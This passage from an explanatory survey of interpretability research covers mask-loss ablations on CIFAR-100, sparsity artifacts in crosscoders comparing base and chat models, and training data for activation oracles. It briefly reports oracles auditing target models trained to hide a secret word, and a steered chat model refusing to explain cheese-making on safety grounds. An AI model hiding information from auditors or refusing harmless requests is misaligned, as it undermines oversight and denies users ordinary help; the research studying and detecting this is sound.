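where x is the image and the noise has the same average and spread as the image's pixels. If the classifier still gives the right answer, the visible pixels were sufficient for it.

Training minimises the sum of five equally weighted losses. Two measure classification errors, one on masked images and one on unmasked ones. The sparsity loss pushes the mask's values towards a chosen distribution in which most are close to 0 or 1. The smoothness loss penalises differences between neighbouring pixels of the mask. The consistency loss encourages the classifier to represent the masked and unmasked images in the same way.

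Formby and colleagues removed the losses in turn and retrained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They measured accuracy and an insertion score. For the insertion score, they started from pure noise, added an image's pixels in the order of importance given by the mask, and tracked the probability of the predicted class. The score is the area under this probability curve, so it is high when the most important pixels are enough for a confident prediction.

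| Version | Accuracy, unmasked (%) | Accuracy, masked (%) | Insertion score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five losses | 73.81 | 67.19 | 61.06 |
| No sparsity loss | 74.92 | 74.92 | 27.35 |
| No smoothness loss | 74.60 | 67.33 | 58.88 |
| No consistency loss | 72.98 | 65.26 | 59.16 |
| No masked classification loss | 72.63 | 61.26 | 58.61 |
| Classification losses only | 75.00 | 75.03 | 27.81 |

The two versions without the sparsity loss are the most accurate on masked images, beating the full method by almost 8 points. But without that loss, the masks are almost uniformly white, so the classifier sees the whole image and the mask gives no information about which pixels matter.

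The table also shows that the effect of the smoothness and consistency losses depends on the sparsity loss. Removing either one lowers the insertion score by about 2 points when the sparsity loss is present, but removing both changes the score by less than half a point when it is absent. Without the sparsity loss, the two losses have little effect because a white mask, which has no differences between neighbouring pixels and leaves the image unchanged, satisfies both perfectly.

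The fall in the insertion score from 61 to 27 may exaggerate the damage. A classifier trained with white masks has never seen images that are partly noise, so it might do badly on them whatever order the pixels are added in. Adding pixels in random order for each version would show how much of the drop comes from this unfamiliarity. However, the white masks alone show that the method failed.

Removing the masked classification loss lowers accuracy on masked images by 6 points. In Formby and colleagues' table, accuracy is slightly higher without the smoothness loss, although they say this loss also improves accuracy. The difference on masked images is 0.14 points. Elsewhere they report a different accuracy, 67.04%, for what seems to be the same full model, so a gap this small is probably noise.

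The sparsity loss doesn't guarantee a useful mask either. On ultrasound scans, the mask could largely satisfy the loss by hiding the black background, and it often kept most of the scan itself. Formby and colleagues rejected a simpler L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the mask's values, without testing it, because the network could satisfy it by dimming the whole mask.

### Concepts that seemed to belong to one model

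An L1 penalty caused a different problem in crosscoders, where it created many of the results that researchers wanted to explain. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024 as a way to compare two models, such as a base model and the chat model that developers make from it by further training. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for both models:

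base activation ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

chat activation ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

Each latent j has one activation strength f_j, shared by both models, and two directions, b_j for the base model and c_j for the chat model. If b_j is close to zero, the latent contributes only to the chat model. Researchers took these "chat-only" latents to be concepts the model had learned in chat training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced many of these latents to the sparsity penalty. The original crosscoder adds

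λ · [f₁(‖b₁‖ + ‖c₁‖) + f₂(‖b₂‖ + ‖c₂‖) + …]

to the reconstruction error, where ‖b‖ is the length of b. This penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only in two ways.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. In a simplified version with one latent and f = 1, training chooses each direction's length d to minimise

(s − d)² + λd

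where s is the concept's strength. The best length is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the chat direction has a length of 0.8 and the base direction has a length of zero. The base model contains the concept, but the crosscoder leaves it out.

The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. A shared latent with an activation of 2 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of λ × 2 × (1 + 1) = 4λ. Two separate latents with the same activation and direction length have a combined penalty of λ × (2 × 1 + 2 × 1), which is also 4λ, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent.

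Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active but doesn't penalise the lengths of the directions. This removes the cause of complete shrinkage. It also discourages splitting, because two latents use up twice as much of the limit as one.

They then tested whether supposedly chat-only latents were also present in the base model. Their method, Latent Scaling, finds the scaling factor that makes a latent's chat contribution best fit the base activations, and divides that factor by the one that best fits the chat activations. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. The table counts latents whose direction in the base model is at most a fifth as long as in the chat model, and treats a latent as falsely identified as chat-only if its ratio is above 0.6.

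| Further-trained model | L1: latents found | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents found | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |

For Gemma's chat model, the list shrank from 3,176 latents to 134, of which only one was false. But by a stricter limit of 0.2 on the ratios, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 latents that were truly specific to chat, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder, so the list of 134 must leave out many genuine ones.

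### Checking the latents by their effects

The usual scores would not have revealed the problem. With about 100 latents active at a time, the two Gemma crosscoders explained roughly 84% and 88% of the variance. They also captured the differences in behaviour between the base and chat models about equally well. To measure this, Minder and colleagues added the chat contributions of chosen latents to the base model's activations, ran the chat model from there, and calculated how far its predictions were from the normal chat model's. With either crosscoder, adding every latent closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start.

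The difference appeared when they used the lengths of the latents' directions to pick out the most chat-specific ones and split these into a top and a bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of responses and the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead of length nearly matched the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned some genuine chat concepts, but the lengths of its directions did not identify them.

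The two crosscoders differed in more than the sparsity rule, so comparing them doesn't isolate that rule's effect. Their directions started at different lengths, and the BatchTopK version had an extra loss to revive unused latents. Latent Scaling avoids this problem because it finds false latents within the L1 crosscoder alone.

BatchTopK is also biased towards shared latents. A latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total error by 1.2, so it takes priority over one that lowers the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but the number of genuine ones did not increase because splitting became more common.

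The latents that survived were mostly easy to interpret. Some responded to requests for harmful instructions, to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. When the researchers steered the chat model with the latent for harmful requests, the model at first refused to explain how to make cheese, citing safety. But over whole responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it did reconstruct.

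### Training data for activation oracles

In the three cases so far, the original measure was misleading. Interchange accuracy and classification accuracy improved when researchers removed a necessary constraint, and a faulty penalty increased the number of apparent discoveries. To find these faults, researchers had to use an untrained network, inspect the masks and test each latent separately. With activation oracles, the original measure was enough because it already tested the ability that the added parts were supposed to improve.

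An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained to answer many kinds of questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training data | Examples | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt questions | 64,000 | Describe the tone that the assistant was told to use |
| Classification | 336,000 | Say whether a statement is true |
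| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the words before or after the activations |

The system prompt questions come from LatentQA, the collection used to train the earlier verbalizer LIT. Karvonen and colleagues added the other two kinds one at a time. They tested the oracles on new classification datasets and on tasks quite unlike the training data, such as uncovering a secret that the target model had learned to hide. The full mixture was best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

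One of these tests was a new version of the shuffled PersonaQA dataset, whose facts only the target model had learned. With the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. Many answers were each correct for only three to five of the 100 people, so guessing is unlikely to explain 14%. With Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was about 35%, and the differences between training mixtures were within the margin of error. Its oracles were trained differently, which may be why the added data had no clear effect.

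Each addition also increased the amount of training, so Karvonen and colleagues ran another comparison on Qwen3-8B. They limited the full mixture to 400,000 examples, the same number as system prompt questions and classification together. Context prediction made up 60% of this smaller mixture, leaving far fewer examples of the other two kinds, but the oracle still did better on most measures than one trained on those two kinds alone. The benefit of context prediction therefore doesn't come only from having more examples. Training on all million examples helped further. A version trained on a million examples of only system prompt questions and classification would show whether quantity alone could have produced the same gain.

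The benefit of extra data also depended on which activations the oracle received. In one test, the target model gives hints about a secret word that it has learned never to say. Given activations from the whole prompt, an oracle trained only on system prompt questions found the word 4.4% of the time, while one trained on the full mixture found it 21% of the time. The first oracle's accuracy rose to 21.6% when it received one well-chosen activation instead. The full-mixture oracle also improved with a single activation, so choosing a better input doesn't replace the extra data. Testing only whole prompts would have underestimated the first oracle, but an auditor who doesn't know the secret has no easy way to find the best activation.

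The smaller oracle was also more sensitive to the learning rate. On a test of whether the target model had inferred the user's gender, it scored 91% with its best learning rate and 65% with the next best, while the oracle trained on the full mixture scored similarly across most learning rates. Karvonen and colleagues also tried a fourth kind of training data, explanations of sparse autoencoder latents, but left it out because the results were mixed and did not justify the added complexity.

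*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports problems with both the system prompt questions and the context prediction task, though imperfect training data can still improve an oracle. It proposes better conversations, text written by the target model and activations from several layers, but identifies a better replacement for context prediction as the likely source of the largest further gains.
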